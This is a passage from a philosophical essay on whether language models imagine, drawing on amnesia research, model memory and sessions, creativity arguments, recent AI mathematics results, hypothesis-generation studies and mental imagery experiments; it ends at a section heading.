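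Mullally and Maguire reply that the patients who showed no deficit were not really amnesic, because their memory problems were mild and not statistically significant. This explanation less clearly covers the sixth patient. P01 also weakens the reply by showing that severe amnesia does not always come with poor imagining. Maguire helped to devise the scene construction theory, so the review is partly a defence of it.

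Later studies further support the theory. Mullally and Maguire report that the original result held up in seven new patients. Patients could vividly imagine single objects, but could not combine the parts of a scene even when a researcher supplied all of them. One patient trying to imagine a scene said, "There is no scene in front of me here." In another laboratory, amnesic patients who were poor at imagining their own future could still tell detailed stories about drawings of scenes, so a general problem with storytelling is unlikely.

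People who have been amnesic since early life do better. *Imagining fictitious and future experiences* (Maguire, Vargha-Khadem and Hassabis, 2010) describes Jon, who had also lost about half the volume of his hippocampi. He could richly imagine invented scenes and scenes from his own future. A second such patient, H.C., could also construct future scenarios, according to the title of *Patient HC with developmental amnesia can construct future scenarios*.

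Mullally and Maguire suggest that such people work out their descriptions with effort from general knowledge, without truly visualising anything. If so, a person can do well on the task without building a scene, and a language model might too. But the suggestion risks making the theory hard to refute. If researchers take poor descriptions as evidence that a patient cannot imagine, and attribute good ones to general knowledge, no description could count against the theory. They would need some other sign that these patients are not building a scene, such as different brain activity or errors about layout.

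Clark, Hotchin and colleagues (2019), in *Identifying the Cognitive Processes Underpinning Hippocampal-Dependent Tasks*, tested 217 healthy adults on scene construction, memory for their own lives, imagining their own future and navigation. People who recalled their past in more detail also imagined their future more richly, with a regression coefficient of 0.39. When the analysis accounted for scene construction, the coefficient fell to 0.06, which was not statistically different from zero. The link between scene construction and future thinking did not disappear in this way when the analysis accounted for memory.

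This fits the scene construction account, but the comparison favours that account because the future thinking test used the same procedure and scoring as the scene construction test, while the memory test used a different method. Two similar tests will tend to agree whatever the underlying process. The result for navigation is more convincing, because scene construction also explained the link between memory and navigation, which the team measured quite differently.

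The deficit also does not affect every kind of imagining. In *Counterfactual thinking in patients with amnesia*, Mullally and Maguire (2014) gave amnesic patients two tasks about what might have been, neither about their own lives. The patients did about as well as healthy people. They could take a sequence of events apart, add or rearrange elements, and produce a plausible alternative.

These studies suggest that a person can imagine an ordinary scene without remembering particular events, as long as they have general knowledge and some way of arranging the scene in space. Supposing that things had gone differently seems to require even less. A model's lack of episodic memory is therefore a weak reason to deny that it can imagine a beach or reason from a false premise. The studies are about human brains, though, and a machine might need less, or something else.

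Imagining one's own future probably takes more than building a scene, because the scene must also be placed in time. Schacter and colleagues cite a study in which patients with Parkinson's disease were worse than healthy people at imagining future events but normal at imagining scenes with no date. They also describe an experiment in which people mentally took a familiar walk, placing it in the past, the future or the present. Some brain regions were more active for the past and future walks, but the hippocampus and its surroundings were not. Imagining one's own future also requires knowing something about oneself. Jon could do it despite his amnesia, perhaps by using facts he knew about himself. Such facts may be enough, but a system without any could only describe the future of a generic person.

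### What a language model has in place of memory

A model's weights hold what it learned in training. They resemble what psychologists call semantic memory, or general knowledge, because they let a model state that markets have stalls and that museums close in the evening. But a model can recount the first moon landing without having lived through it or remembering when it read about it. Training changes the weights without recording when each change happened.

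The context holds the text of the current session. For text that fits in it, the context is more exact than human memory, since the model can copy a sentence from an hour earlier without a mistake. During a session, the system usually also keeps some of the numbers it computed for earlier tokens, to avoid recomputing them. These numbers can carry information that the text does not state outright, but they add no lasting memory, because the same weights would produce practically the same numbers from the same text. When a long session outgrows the context, some products replace its earlier parts with a summary, and the model loses whatever the summary omits.

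Some products also store text between sessions. OpenAI added such a feature to ChatGPT in 2024 and extended it in 2025 to draw on earlier conversations, and other companies offer similar features. In one common design, the product saves short notes, such as the user's job or preferred writing style, and adds them to the context of later sessions. In another, the model searches past conversations and the product adds the relevant passages to the context. Models that work on long tasks may also write files and read them again days later. In each design, the model's weights stay the same, and it receives information from earlier sessions as text.

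It is debatable whether such notes amount to episodic memory. They are like the diary of an amnesic person, who can read that she went to the beach on Tuesday without recalling it. The event still caused the entry, and the entry can guide what she does next. A saved transcript is also far more complete than most diaries. But most stored notes are about the user, and a model can read a note about a session that never took place as easily as a true one. Notes therefore give a model information about its past, but showing that they let it remember anything would take a further argument.

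### Which kinds of imagining these stores could support

Attitude imagining needs somewhere to keep a premise and some knowledge to reason from. A model has both within a session, since the premise is in the context and the knowledge is in the weights. The amnesic patients could reason about what might have been, which suggests that attitude imagining needs no other memory.

A tester has to check for quarantining while the premise is still present. If a model writes a story in which Paris is the capital of Italy, and a fresh session then gives the capital as Rome, the right answer is not evidence of quarantining, because the new session doesn't contain the story. Stored notes can carry a premise into later sessions. A product might save "the user lives on a spaceship" after an evening of pretend play, and a later session might offer travel advice based on that note. That would be a real failure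 to keep fiction apart from fact, though the software that saved the note would be partly at fault.

Constructive imagining can also take place in one session. To imagine a market, a model can draw on its weights for what markets usually contain and on the context for what it has already placed there. The patients could produce relevant details, and their main difficulty was making them fit together, so a test should measure how well the details fit. A language model can produce relevant details in almost any quantity, so a tester would learn little from scoring richness. The tester would learn more by asking what the imagined visitor sees after turning left at the fish stall and checking whether the answer agrees with one from ten questions earlier.

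Whether a model is capable of imagistic imagining depends on whether its activations contain anything perceptual. Memory, in the form of a long context or a full set of notes, would not guarantee that they do.

Imagining one's own future is the hardest case. A model can plan the rest of a session by drawing on the short past in its context. For instance, it might expect the user to reject a third draft for the same reason as the first two. Without notes, it has no episodes from before the session, so if asked to imagine next week, it can only use what it learned in training about language models in general. This puts it in much the same position as H.M. With notes from fifty earlier sessions, it could combine details from several of them into a specific scene, which is at least the kind of operation Schacter and Addis describe. The scene would count as the model's own future only if the earlier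 sessions, the present one and next week's all belong to the same thing.

### Whether a model can practise

On Kind's theory, a skill has to improve with practice. A model can improve in at least two ways, one of which is training. In pretraining, the model learns to predict text that others wrote, which is more like reading a great many novels than practising imagining. Posttraining can come closer to practice. In reinforcement learning, a widely used posttraining method, the model attempts a problem, a program or a person scores the attempt, and an algorithm adjusts the weights to make successful attempts more likely. This process includes what people normally mean by practice: repeated attempts, feedback and lasting improvement.

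Practice can leave a skill behind without leaving a memory, so something that cannot remember practising may still have practised. The psychologist Brenda Milner found that H.M. became better, over several days, at tracing a star that he could see only in a mirror, although he never remembered having done it before.

The other way is learning within a session. If a user corrects a model's first few answers, its later ones often improve, even though the weights do not change. The gain disappears when the session ends, so it seems more like a musician's warm-up than a year of practice. Kind's condition does not specify how long an improvement must last, but an ability that is lost after each conversation is a skill only in a weak sense.

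For a released model without notes, posttraining meets the condition best, but it ends before outside testers see the model. Testers can observe only the weaker kind of improvement unless the model's weights are public. If they are, a tester could train the model on one set of scenes, with feedback on layout, and see whether it improves on scenes of a different kind. Notes fall in between. A model that saves the advice "work out the compass directions first" may do better the next day, but any other model that read the note would too.

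### The weights, the session and the character

The weights are the natural choice when the claim is about an ability, because they last, are the same in every conversation, and are what training improves. But weights stored on a disk aren't imagining anything, just as a person in dreamless sleep isn't. It is also awkward to credit the weights with particular episodes of imagining, because they may be producing one story in which a college burns down and, at the same moment, another in which it survives, and no single imaginer seems to be supposing both. Nor do the weights alone determine behaviour, since the developer's instructions and the randomness setting also affect the answers.

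A running session fits particular episodes better. It has a beginning and a premise, which it can develop or contradict. But it is an odd sort of individual. Its replies may come from different computers. If a user regenerates the last reply, the session splits into two versions with a shared past. Someone could also copy the whole text into a new window, and the same model would carry on much as before. A session is therefore better understood as a course of processing defined by a text and a set of weights than as a particular machine at work.

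Splitting a session can also help test whether a model has settled details it has not mentioned. Suppose a model has described a market stall without giving the colour of its awning. The tester makes twenty copies of the session and asks each one for the colour. If all twenty answer "green", the model may have settled on green before the question, or it may just think that awnings are usually green. The tester can check by asking the same question about a stall described in a different session. If the answers vary widely, the scene probably had no definite colour until someone asked. That would count against the idea that the model already had a complete picture of the stall and took the colour from it, but it would not show that the model had failed to imagine a stall, since people also leave many details of an imagined scene unsettled.

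The third candidate is the character. Posttraining gives most chatbots a helpful assistant's manner, but a user can ask the same model to speak as a pirate instead. If the pirate says he is picturing an island, he pictures it only in the story, as Hamlet thinks about death only in the play. The same may be true when the assistant says it is picturing an island, since the same network produces that remark by the same process. Training on human conversation would make the remark likely whether or not anything in the system matched it. A test that relied on what the character says about itself could therefore measure how well the model writes dialogue.

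The assistant's dispositions come from the weights and appear in sessions, so a tester can study them there without counting the assistant as a third imaginer. These dispositions should still be taken seriously. The assistant is arguably less like Hamlet than like a person's own personality, because it is fairly stable across sessions and influences what the system does as well as what it writes, for example when it declines to send a threatening email.

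The character still affects how a test should be designed. If a model playing a flat-earther denies that the earth is round, it has kept to its role and has not confused fiction with fact. To find out what the model treats as true, a tester needs to end the role-play clearly and then ask the ordinary assistant the factual question.

The most workable choice is to attribute whatever ability to imagine there is to the weights, under stated settings, and any particular act of imagining to a session. People make the same distinction between an ability and its use when they say that someone has a good imagination and that she spent the morning imagining a holiday.

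### One task, two ways of running it

Suppose a tester writes twenty cues like those Hassabis and colleagues used. For each cue, the model describes a scene and answers five questions about where things are in it. The tester can put all twenty cues into one long session or start a fresh session for each. McCarty and Morales ran their letter puzzles both ways.

Fresh sessions give twenty separate samples of what the weights can do without practice. In one long session, the model can see its earlier scenes and answers. These may help it, or details may carry over by mistake, such as a fishing boat from the beach scene appearing in the museum scene. The twenty results are then not independent, because a mistake in the second scene can affect all the later ones. To learn how long sessions behave, a tester therefore has to run many of them, with the cues in a different order each time.

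The table shows how the choice of imaginer affects the reading of some invented results, in which fresh sessions always average 60 percent correct.

| Scores in the long sessions | If the weights are the imaginer | If each session is the imaginer |
|---|---|---|
| Stay near 60 percent | The ability is the same with or without earlier scenes in view | Sessions do not improve with practice |
| Rise from 60 to 80 percent | The unpractised ability is 60 percent, and the weights also support learning from examples | Sessions improve with practice, if the gain survives further checks |
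| Fall from 60 to 40 percent | The ability is there, but a crowded context interferes with it | Sessions do not keep their scenes apart |

A rise in scores needs the most checking, because the model may only have learned what kind of answer the tester wants. To rule this out, the tester can run other long sessions whose early items have the same format but an unrelated subject, such as train timetables. If scores on the later scenes rise just as much, the model has become used to the format, not better at building scenes.

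The choice also affects comparisons with people. Human participants usually take all the items in one sitting and remember the earlier ones, so the long session is closer to their situation. Twenty fresh sessions are more like testing one person with amnesia who forgets each cue before seeing the next. If people improve as they go along, comparing a model's fresh-session scores with those of healthy people could underestimate the model.

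A session is fresh only if the product carries nothing into it from earlier ones. Testers who use a consumer app should turn off its memory features or use a new account, and report which they did. If they want to test the whole product, including its saved notes, they should leave the memory features on. A good score then depends on the weights, the notes and the software that chose what to save, so another user with different notes might get a different result.

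## Whether novel output shows imagination

A model's output is the easiest evidence to collect, whether a tester attributes imagination to the weights or to a single session. Some of this output is plainly new, including proofs of theorems that mathematicians had tried to prove for decades. If creative work can only come from imagination, such output would show that models imagine, and testers would not need to look inside them.

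### The argument from creativity

Langland-Hassan defends this shortcut. The argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. All genuinely creative products result from imagination.
2. Some products of AI systems are genuinely creative.
3. Therefore, some AI systems imagine.

The evidence that some outputs are creative is much stronger than it was in late 2023, when Langland-Hassan offered GPT-4's short poem as an example. In May 2026 an OpenAI model settled the unit distance conjecture, an 80-year-old problem in geometry. Experts called its method "clever" and "elegant", according to Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI’s biggest math breakthrough yet*. In October OpenAI released 372 more results on open problems. In *The Mathocalypse* (2026), the computer scientist Scott Aaronson wrote of the "clever new ideas" in all of these papers. The Straits Times' *‘Breathtaking’, ‘devastating’: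 Mathematics reels after new OpenAI release* (2026) quotes a mathematician who thought a human would have earned "an instant Fields Medal".

People also contributed little to the individual results. Slashdot's *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock* (2026) reports OpenAI's claim that a single agent produced almost all of them from a single prompt. But the model had tried about 4,000 major open problems, according to *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026), so it made progress on roughly 9 percent of them. That rate is remarkably high for such problems, but looking only at the successes would make the model seem more reliable than it is.

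Fletcher and Benveniste (2025) hold in *Narrative Creativity* that creativity in storytelling will always be mechanically impossible for computers. This may be a claim about how computers work, in which case it doesn't contradict Langland-Hassan, who judges creativity mainly by the product. Readers can check the claim if it is about the stories themselves.

The premise that creativity requires imagination is harder to check. Some psychologists simply assert it, including Gotlieb, Hyde and colleagues (2019) in *Imagination Is the Seed of Creativity*. Philosophers are often more cautious. In *Explaining Imagination*, Langland-Hassan notes that many philosophers would be tempted to say that a book on imagination is not about creativity. They might explain that creativity is something like a personality trait, while imagining is using a type of mental state.

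Langland-Hassan connects imagination with creativity because people understand what makes a product creative better than they understand what makes a mental episode a case of imagining. On this view, "imagination" came into the language partly as a name for whatever kind of thinking produces creative work. This creates a presumption that creative works come from imagining, which Langland-Hassan thinks only strong new evidence should overturn.

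### Marisol

Amy Kind's counterexample is Marisol, an invented character who finds a creative solution to a difficult mathematical problem. Marisol applies rules she has already learned in an unusual way, but every step feels natural and even automatic. She never pauses to consider what to do next, and she forms no mental images. Kind sees no special reason to think that Marisol used her imagination. If she didn't, some creative products do not result from imagination, and the argument fails.

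Langland-Hassan argues that neither Marisol's lack of imagery nor the ease with which she worked shows that she wasn't imagining. Many philosophers accept that people can imagine without images, and artists often report that their best ideas arrive without effort or control. If automatic thinking were never imagining, these artists would not have been imagining either, and Langland-Hassan sees no good reason to restrict the word in this way.

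This reply shows that Marisol may have been imagining, but gives little reason to think she was. She could have done attitude imagining without images, but Kind doesn't describe her as supposing anything. The only remaining reason to think she imagined is that her solution was creative. That counts only for someone who already accepts that creativity requires imagination, which is the claim her case was meant to test.

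The word "genuinely" causes a further problem. Suppose a simple program tries every possible sequence of ten steps through the rules of algebra and prints any that proves an open conjecture. Its output could be new, surprising and valuable, yet few people would say that the program had imagined anything. A defender of the argument could reply that such a proof is not genuinely creative. But then judging whether an output was genuinely creative would require knowing how the system had produced it, which the argument was meant to avoid.

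Langland-Hassan puts one condition on the process: the novelty must not come from a programmer who wrote the system's responses in advance. Trained networks meet this condition because nobody writes the rules they follow. But the search program also meets it, since its programmer did not know which proof it would find. Excluding the program would require a stronger condition, based on an account of what imagining involves.

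### What a presumption is worth

An argument with an uncertain premise can still raise the probability of its conclusion. Suppose a tester is 90 percent confident that a model's proof is creative, and 70 percent confident that creative products require imagination even when a machine makes them. The probability that both are true is at least 0.9 + 0.7 − 1 = 0.6, so the probability that the model has imagination is also at least 0.6. That probability could be higher, since the model might have imagination even if creativity does not require it.

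The figure of 70 percent is hard to justify, though, because the evidence that creativity requires imagination comes from people. People imagine so often that it is difficult to find someone who was creative but certainly not imagining, and Kind had to invent an example. A pattern that holds among people is least reliable for systems that work very differently, as language models do.

The argument also doesn't identify the process behind a model's creative work. If "imagination" partly means whatever process such work requires, then a creative model has that process, but it might involve supposing things, forming something like images, building a scene piece by piece, or none of these. A tester therefore learns almost nothing from the argument about whether the model meets Nanay's condition or Currie and Ravenscroft's.

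The presumption can shift the burden of explanation to those who agree that a proof is creative but deny that the model imagined anything. They ought to say what was missing. If they say it was mental imagery or supposition, researchers can look for it directly, but if they say it was consciousness or agency, the disagreement is not really about the proof.

### The objection that models only recombine

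Many people would reject the argument at an earlier step, because they think models only rearrange what they learned from. The science fiction writer Ted Chiang made an influential version of this objection in 2023, when he compared ChatGPT to a blurry JPEG of the web, a compressed copy that has lost much of the original's detail. The model seems to understand its sources because it rarely repeats them exactly, but Chiang thought a blurry copy of unoriginal work was a poor starting point for making something original.

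Langland-Hassan replies that the comparison cannot explain how models answer questions that were not in their training data. In one experiment, Microsoft researchers told GPT-4 about an employee who avoided a task and then bragged about it, and GPT-4 gave plausible reasons for both. Langland-Hassan also points out that much human art is derivative. Bob Dylan was heavily influenced by Woody Guthrie, and nobody concludes that Dylan was not creative.

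Recombining familiar ideas can be creative. An essay published by the Institute of Art and Ideas distinguishes three types of creativity. Combinational creativity puts familiar ideas together in unfamiliar ways. Exploratory creativity finds new possibilities within an existing style of thinking, and transformational creativity changes the style itself. Recombination may also be part of imagining, and Schacter and Addis hold that it is part of imagining future events.

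Training also does more than compress text. AlphaGo, the program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, used strategies that experts did not recognise. According to a study that Langland-Hassan cites, human players' moves became better and more varied after such programs appeared. AlphaGo began by studying human games, while its successor, AlphaGo Zero, learned from scratch, but both improved by playing against themselves. Reinforcement learning can similarly help a language model go beyond the text it learned from, because it rewards a proof for being correct and not for resembling earlier proofs.

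None of this shows that a particular output is original. A model can solve one problem in a new way and the next by copying an existing solution, so a tester has to check each case.

### Showing that an output is new to the system

A mistake by OpenAI shows why the check matters. In October 2025 an OpenAI vice-president announced that GPT-5 had solved ten open problems posed by Paul Erdős. Thomas Bloom, who maintains a database of these problems, soon pointed out that the model had found solutions already in the published literature (Live in the Future, 2026). The problems were "open" only in that the database did not list an answer. Finding the solutions was useful, but it was not evidence that the model could have produced them.

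One way to avoid this is to use items that have never been published, as McCarty and Morales did when they wrote new letter puzzles. For harder material, testers can ask experts for problems the experts have solved but not published. First Proof, a challenge that OpenAI attempted in February 2026, consisted of ten such research problems. At least a couple had been open for years before their authors solved them, according to OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026). These problems are a good check as long as the solutions stay private until the models have answered, though the method that solves one may already appear in an earlier paper.

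Another way is to search the training data. Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science*, wanted models to propose hypotheses for research papers that already had their own. They left out papers from arXiv, the large preprint site for physics, mathematics and computing, because training data commonly includes its full text. They then searched a sample of Dolma, a public collection of training text, for paragraphs from 8,000 papers hosted on other sites. They counted a paragraph as present if more than half of its ten-word sequences turned up. Four paragraphs did, but inspection showed that all four had matched only because they contained common phrases.

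This is weaker evidence than it looks. The papers dated from 2024, and the version of Dolma that Bao and colleagues searched came out in January of that year, so it could hardly have contained them. They also searched only a sample of 10 billion tokens out of about 3 trillion. A search for exact word sequences misses paraphrases, and outsiders cannot search the private data behind most leading models. Bao and colleagues accept that they cannot rule out contamination, particularly for closed models.

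A question can also reveal its answer. For example, "does A increase B?" contains the hypothesis that A increases B. Bao and colleagues had a model rephrase 1,000 of the human hypotheses in 20 ways each, and found a similarity threshold that identified 95 percent of the rephrasings. They then discarded any question containing a sentence that scored above this threshold when compared with the authors' hypotheses. Two people checked 300 of the remaining questions. One judged that 92 percent gave no hint of the direction of the authors' hypotheses, and the other judged that 82 percent gave none.

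The best check is to use a problem that nobody had solved. If mathematicians have worked on a question for fifty years and most expect a different answer from the one the model gives, the model is very unlikely to have read the solution.

### The exponent of matrix multiplication

OpenAI published a result of this kind on 24 November 2026. A matrix is a table of numbers, and multiplying two matrices with *n* rows and *n* columns the ordinary way takes about *n*³ multiplications. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a method that needs only about *n*^2.81 operations. The exponent of matrix multiplication, written ω, is the lowest power of *n* that methods can reach or get arbitrarily close to. It cannot be less than 2, because any method has to produce all *n*² entries of the answer.

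As of 10 August 2026, *Matrix Multiplication*, an entry in an online list of open problems, listed 2.371339 as the best upper bound on ω and 2 as the best lower bound. The working conjecture was that ω is exactly 2. OpenAI's November paper proved that it is 9/4, or 2.25. The difference is substantial: for matrices with 10,000 rows, *n*^2.25 is ten times *n*².

The result came in two parts, as *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (Maier, 2026) describes. On 2 October, OpenAI released a proof that some method reaches an exponent of 9/4. Several researchers soon re-proved or extended it, and Shpilka (2026) explained it for other specialists in *Exposition of OpenAI’s Matrix Multiplication in Exponent 9/4 (and an explicit algorithm)*. The November paper then proved that no method does better. OpenAI also wrote the result about the exponent in Lean, a language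 that lets a computer check every step of a proof.

The number 9/4 was therefore public before the November proof and could have been in the model's training data or context. The proof that the exponent could not go any lower was new. A model that only repeated what people usually write about the problem would have answered 2.

On the way to the main theorem, the model proved that a certain kind of circuit needs more than a fixed number of parts per item to check whether all the items in a list are different. According to Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI's AI Quietly Solved a 1970s Maths Problem*, this answered another question open since the 1970s. OpenAI published the paper without noticing this, and two outside mathematicians pointed it out afterwards, which suggests that nobody had given the model its results.

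### Whether the proof is a real Marisol case

Like Marisol's solution, the model's proof is a creative answer to a hard mathematical problem. It also uses existing mathematics in an unusual way. The October half, for example, starts from a theory Strassen developed and applies it to polynomial multiplication.

But Marisol is a counterexample only because Kind stipulates that she formed no images and never paused, which Kind can do because Marisol is fictional. The model's process can't be stipulated, and a finished proof leaves out the false starts. OpenAI's October results took an average of about three hours of computing each, which Leech and colleagues very roughly estimate at 1 to 20 million tokens. If the November proof took a similar amount of work, the model did not go straight to the answer as Marisol did. Only ten of the October results came with their prompts and a summary of the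 model's attempts, so outsiders know little about how it usually works.

The content of the proof does not settle the question either. Maier explains that its core is geometric. The proof gives certain tables of numbers a "price" that behaves like a distance, and the ratio 9/4 comes from a tripod with three equal arms. A human reader may well picture the tripod, but the model could have worked with the equations alone. The word "tripod" in its paper is no evidence that anything in its activations resembled one.

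The proof's logic is more suggestive of imagination. It supposes that a method better than 9/4 exists, shows that this method would compress certain networks further than is possible, and concludes that none exists. A long proof by contradiction (the whole paper runs to 111 pages) seems to meet Langland-Hassan's condition for attitude imagining, though Nanay would count it as mere supposing. Even on Langland-Hassan's account, the paper shows only that the model wrote out such reasoning, and the thinking that led to it may have been quite different.

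So the case does not refute the claim that creativity requires imagination, because nobody has shown that the model did not imagine anything. It doesn't support the claim either. Mathematicians judged the work new and valuable without deciding whether the model had imagined anything.

### How widely models range

Langland-Hassan concedes that general-purpose models may lack an individual point of view, which matters to creativity. They learn from almost everything on the internet and give none of it special weight, so they may have no distinctive voice. A related worry is that a model might write one striking story and then much the same story for everyone else, so testers need to compare many outputs.

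Bao and colleagues ran the largest study of this kind. They extracted the research puzzle, its background and the authors' hypotheses from each of 121,640 preprints in biology, medicine, chemistry and social science. They gave the puzzle and background to 26 models, and each model proposed as many hypotheses as the authors had. Then they sent authors five of the models' hypotheses for their own paper. Of the 6,749 scientists who took part, 5,259 supplied 25,139 usable sets of ratings, which covered how novel, testable and probable a hypothesis was and whether the scientist would pursue it.

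| Company | Reasoning models | Models used without reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | o1, o3, o3-mini, o4-mini, o4-mini-deep-research | GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4.1 |
| DeepSeek | R1 0528 | V3 |
| Alibaba | Tongyi-deep-research | Qwen-Turbo |
| Google | | Gemini 2.0 Flash and Flash-Lite; Gemma 3 4B, 12B and 27B |
| Meta | | Llama 3.1 8B, 70B and 405B |
| xAI | | Grok-3, Grok-3-mini |
| Microsoft | | Phi-4, Phi-3-mini |
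| Mistral AI | | Mixtral 8×7B, Ministral 3B |

To measure range, the team used an embedding model, which turns text into a list of numbers so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. They subtracted the puzzle's numbers from those of each hypothesis to measure how far, and in what direction, the hypothesis had moved from the puzzle. The models without reasoning clustered together. Those that wrote reasoning tokens before answering ranged more widely, and their spread did not differ significantly from that of the human authors.

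The sameness people complain about in AI writing is therefore not a fixed feature of language models. All the models in the study are much less capable than those of December 2026. Most of the newer models reason before they answer, so the finding about reasoning models is more relevant today. The measure is fairly crude, however. Bao and colleagues acknowledge that it doesn't show whether two hypotheses differ in their subject, the proposed relation or the mechanism behind it.

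The models fell short of people in proposing null hypotheses. Bao and colleagues use the term for predictions that an expected effect is absent, such as that a drug will make no difference to recovery. Human authors proposed one in only 0.8 percent of papers, but every model did so much less often. In 90.6 percent of the cases where human authors proposed one, none of the models did. This is probably because scientists seldom publish such findings, so few appear in the models' training data. The human authors may also have known from preliminary results that an effect was missing.

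Leaving out null hypotheses doesn't show a general failure of imagination. A model can easily write "the drug makes no difference", so the gap is in what it suggests, not in what it can represent. If leaving out null hypotheses showed a lack of imagination, the researchers who wrote more than 99 percent of the papers would lack it too.

The range of a system's output is poor evidence of whether it imagines. A program that strings random words together would produce a wider range of output than any scientist, and people can imagine without coming up with anything new. If imagination is a skill, as Kind holds, range may indicate how well a system imagines, provided there is already some reason to think that it does.

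The study also suggests that these judgments are hard to automate. When Bao and colleagues asked models to rate the hypotheses, the correlation with the scientists' ratings never exceeded 0.35. The models also favoured hypotheses written by models. Gemini 2.5 Flash gave these an average of 6.67 out of 9 for novelty, against 4.36 for the authors' own, a preference the scientists' ratings did not support. Common formulas for novelty, such as counting unfamiliar word pairs, did little better than chance at predicting which of two hypotheses a scientist would find more novel.

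### People working with a model

*Creative or Uncreative Partner* (Lai, Beaty and colleagues, 2026) compared 68 pairs of people with 72 people who each worked with GPT-4o. The partners took turns thinking of unusual uses for everyday objects, such as a brick or a fork, and writing short stories.

McAuliffe (2026) reports in *Q&A* that people working with the model came up with about 12 uses for each object, against about 10 for the human pairs. Their ideas initially scored higher for originality, but the model's ideas averaged about 13 words and the people's about 3, and the advantage disappeared once the researchers accounted for length. The human pairs' ideas also differed more from one another, and the gap grew as the sessions went on. Even with the partner's contributions removed, people had more varied ideas when they worked with another person. A separate experiment with 202 students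 in Germany also favoured human pairs, according to BGR's *Two Humans Are More Creative Than One Human With ChatGPT, Study Shows*.

These results are useful for planning brainstorming sessions, but they are weaker evidence about the model. Lai suggests that people may have been less engaged when their partner was an AI, which would lower the partnership's score regardless of what the model could do alone. GPT-4o is also one of the older models that clustered in Bao and colleagues' study.

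The comparison of variety is also flawed because it treats the weights as the thing that has imagination. The human pairs contained 136 different people, while the same weights supplied the AI partner in all 72 of the other sessions. We should expect some sameness when one source answers 72 times without remembering its earlier answers. That sameness is still bad for a society in which millions of people consult the same few models, but it isn't a sign that any one session lacked imagination.

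### Tests of creative skill

Psychologists' best-known tests of creativity are the Torrance Tests of Creative Thinking, whose verbal tasks include listing unusual uses for an object and guessing the consequences of a strange event. In 2023 Erik Guzik and colleagues gave these tasks to GPT-4 in eight sessions and to 24 undergraduates. In its best session, GPT-4 equalled or beat the top student on fluency, flexibility and originality. Langland-Hassan argued that anyone who still denied GPT-4's creativity would have to say that the test was invalid, or valid only for people.

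The result is now dated, since much stronger models have replaced GPT-4. It was also less of a problem for sceptics than Langland-Hassan suggested. A test can be valid for people because their scores correlate with creative work elsewhere, but that correlation may not hold for a system with a very different background. Fluency, the number of relevant ideas a person produces, is a poor measure of a model that can keep listing ideas indefinitely. The publisher protects the test items by copyright, but people may already have posted similar items and good answers online.

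In 2014, the computer scientist Mark Riedl proposed a version of the Lovelace test that makes prepared answers much less useful. The test is named after Ada Lovelace, who wrote in 1843 that Charles Babbage's planned computing machine could not originate anything. An earlier version, from 2001, required a machine to produce something that its designers could not explain. That standard is now easy to meet, because the designers of a neural network can seldom explain a particular output.

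In Riedl's version, called Lovelace 2.0, a human evaluator chooses a type of work, such as a story or a picture, and a set of constraints in ordinary language. For example, the evaluator might ask for a story in which a lighthouse keeper repays a debt to a goat, nobody speaks, and the last scene takes place before the first. The system passes the round if the evaluator is satisfied that the result is a story and meets every constraint. A referee checks that the request is realistic for an average person. The evaluator then makes the constraints harder each round until the system fails.

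Riedl's score is the average number of rounds that the system passes across all evaluators:

score = (n₁ + n₂ + … + nₖ) / k

Here *k* is the number of evaluators and *nᵢ* is the number of rounds the system passes with evaluator *i*. If three evaluators stop after 4, 7 and 10 successful rounds, the score is 7. Researchers can use the score to compare systems with each other and with people without setting a threshold for creativity.

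A high score is good evidence of creative skill. The evaluators invent the constraints on the spot, so the system is unlikely to have a finished answer in its training data, and a run of successes is unlikely to be luck. The test is less demanding than Boden's definition of creativity because it does not require the work to be surprising or beautiful, but evaluators could also judge those qualities.

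An evaluator who sees only the finished work learns much less about how the system made it than about the work itself. Suppose the task is to write a story about a keeper and a goat that meets certain constraints. One model might keep track of where the keeper and the goat are throughout the story. Another might write twenty drafts, check each against the constraints, and submit the first that passes. Both could submit the same story and get the same score, even though only the first model represented the scene as it wrote.

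## Testing for mental imagery

A reader can't tell from a finished story whether its writer kept track of the scene. Psychologists had the same problem with people, and in the 1980s some designed tasks that a person could apparently solve only by forming and inspecting a mental image. In the best-known one, you imagine a capital "D", turn it 90 degrees to the left so that its flat side is at the bottom, and attach a capital "J" underneath. You then name the object this makes, an umbrella.

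The task shows less about mental imagery in people than it seems to. This weakens the inference that a language model that solves it has a mental image, since that inference assumes the task really requires one.

### The umbrella experiment

Finke, Pinker and Farah (1989), in *Reinterpreting Visual Patterns in Mental Imagery*, used the task to respond to an earlier negative result. In 1985 Deborah Chambers and Daniel Reisberg had shown people drawings that can be seen in two ways, such as one that looks like either a duck or a rabbit. The participants formed a mental image of the drawing and tried to see it the other way. None of them did, but they succeeded after drawing the figure from memory and looking at the drawing. Chambers and Reisberg concluded that a mental image holds only an interpretation, such as "duck", and no raw shape that a person could reinterpret.

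Finke and colleagues described their figures in words, so nobody could have noticed the answer while looking at a picture. In one experiment, 12 students closed their eyes and followed a series of instructions for imagining a figure, then named the result and drew it. They had named the intended object 58 percent of the time when their drawing was right and never when it was badly wrong, which suggests that the answers came from the figure they had imagined and not from hints in the instructions.

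A student who hears "D" and "J" might still guess "umbrella" early, so in a further experiment 12 new students guessed after every step. Nobody identified any of the six objects after the first step. After the second, three of 72 guesses were correct, all of an hourglass. Eleven students built the umbrella correctly, and ten of them named it at the end, but the umbrella was the easiest item. Only one of the eight students who built the pine tree correctly recognised it, and none of the four who built the clock face did.

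The argument is that a person who recognizes an umbrella from the phrase "a J attached to a D on its side" must have kept information about the shape, because the phrase doesn't mention umbrellas. Finke and colleagues illustrate this with two machines that film a checkerboard and record whether the pieces form an "X", but only one keeps its footage afterward. If someone later asks whether the pieces also formed a tilted plus sign, only that machine can be used to answer the question.

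The experiment is therefore strong evidence that a mental image is more than a label. But someone could also remember the shape as a list of facts, such as "a half-disc with its flat side down, a vertical line from the middle of that side, a hook to the left at the bottom", and reach the same answer by comparing the list with what they know about umbrellas. So the task shows that people keep the geometry of what they imagine, but not whether they keep it as something like a picture.

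### The dispute between Kosslyn and Pylyshyn

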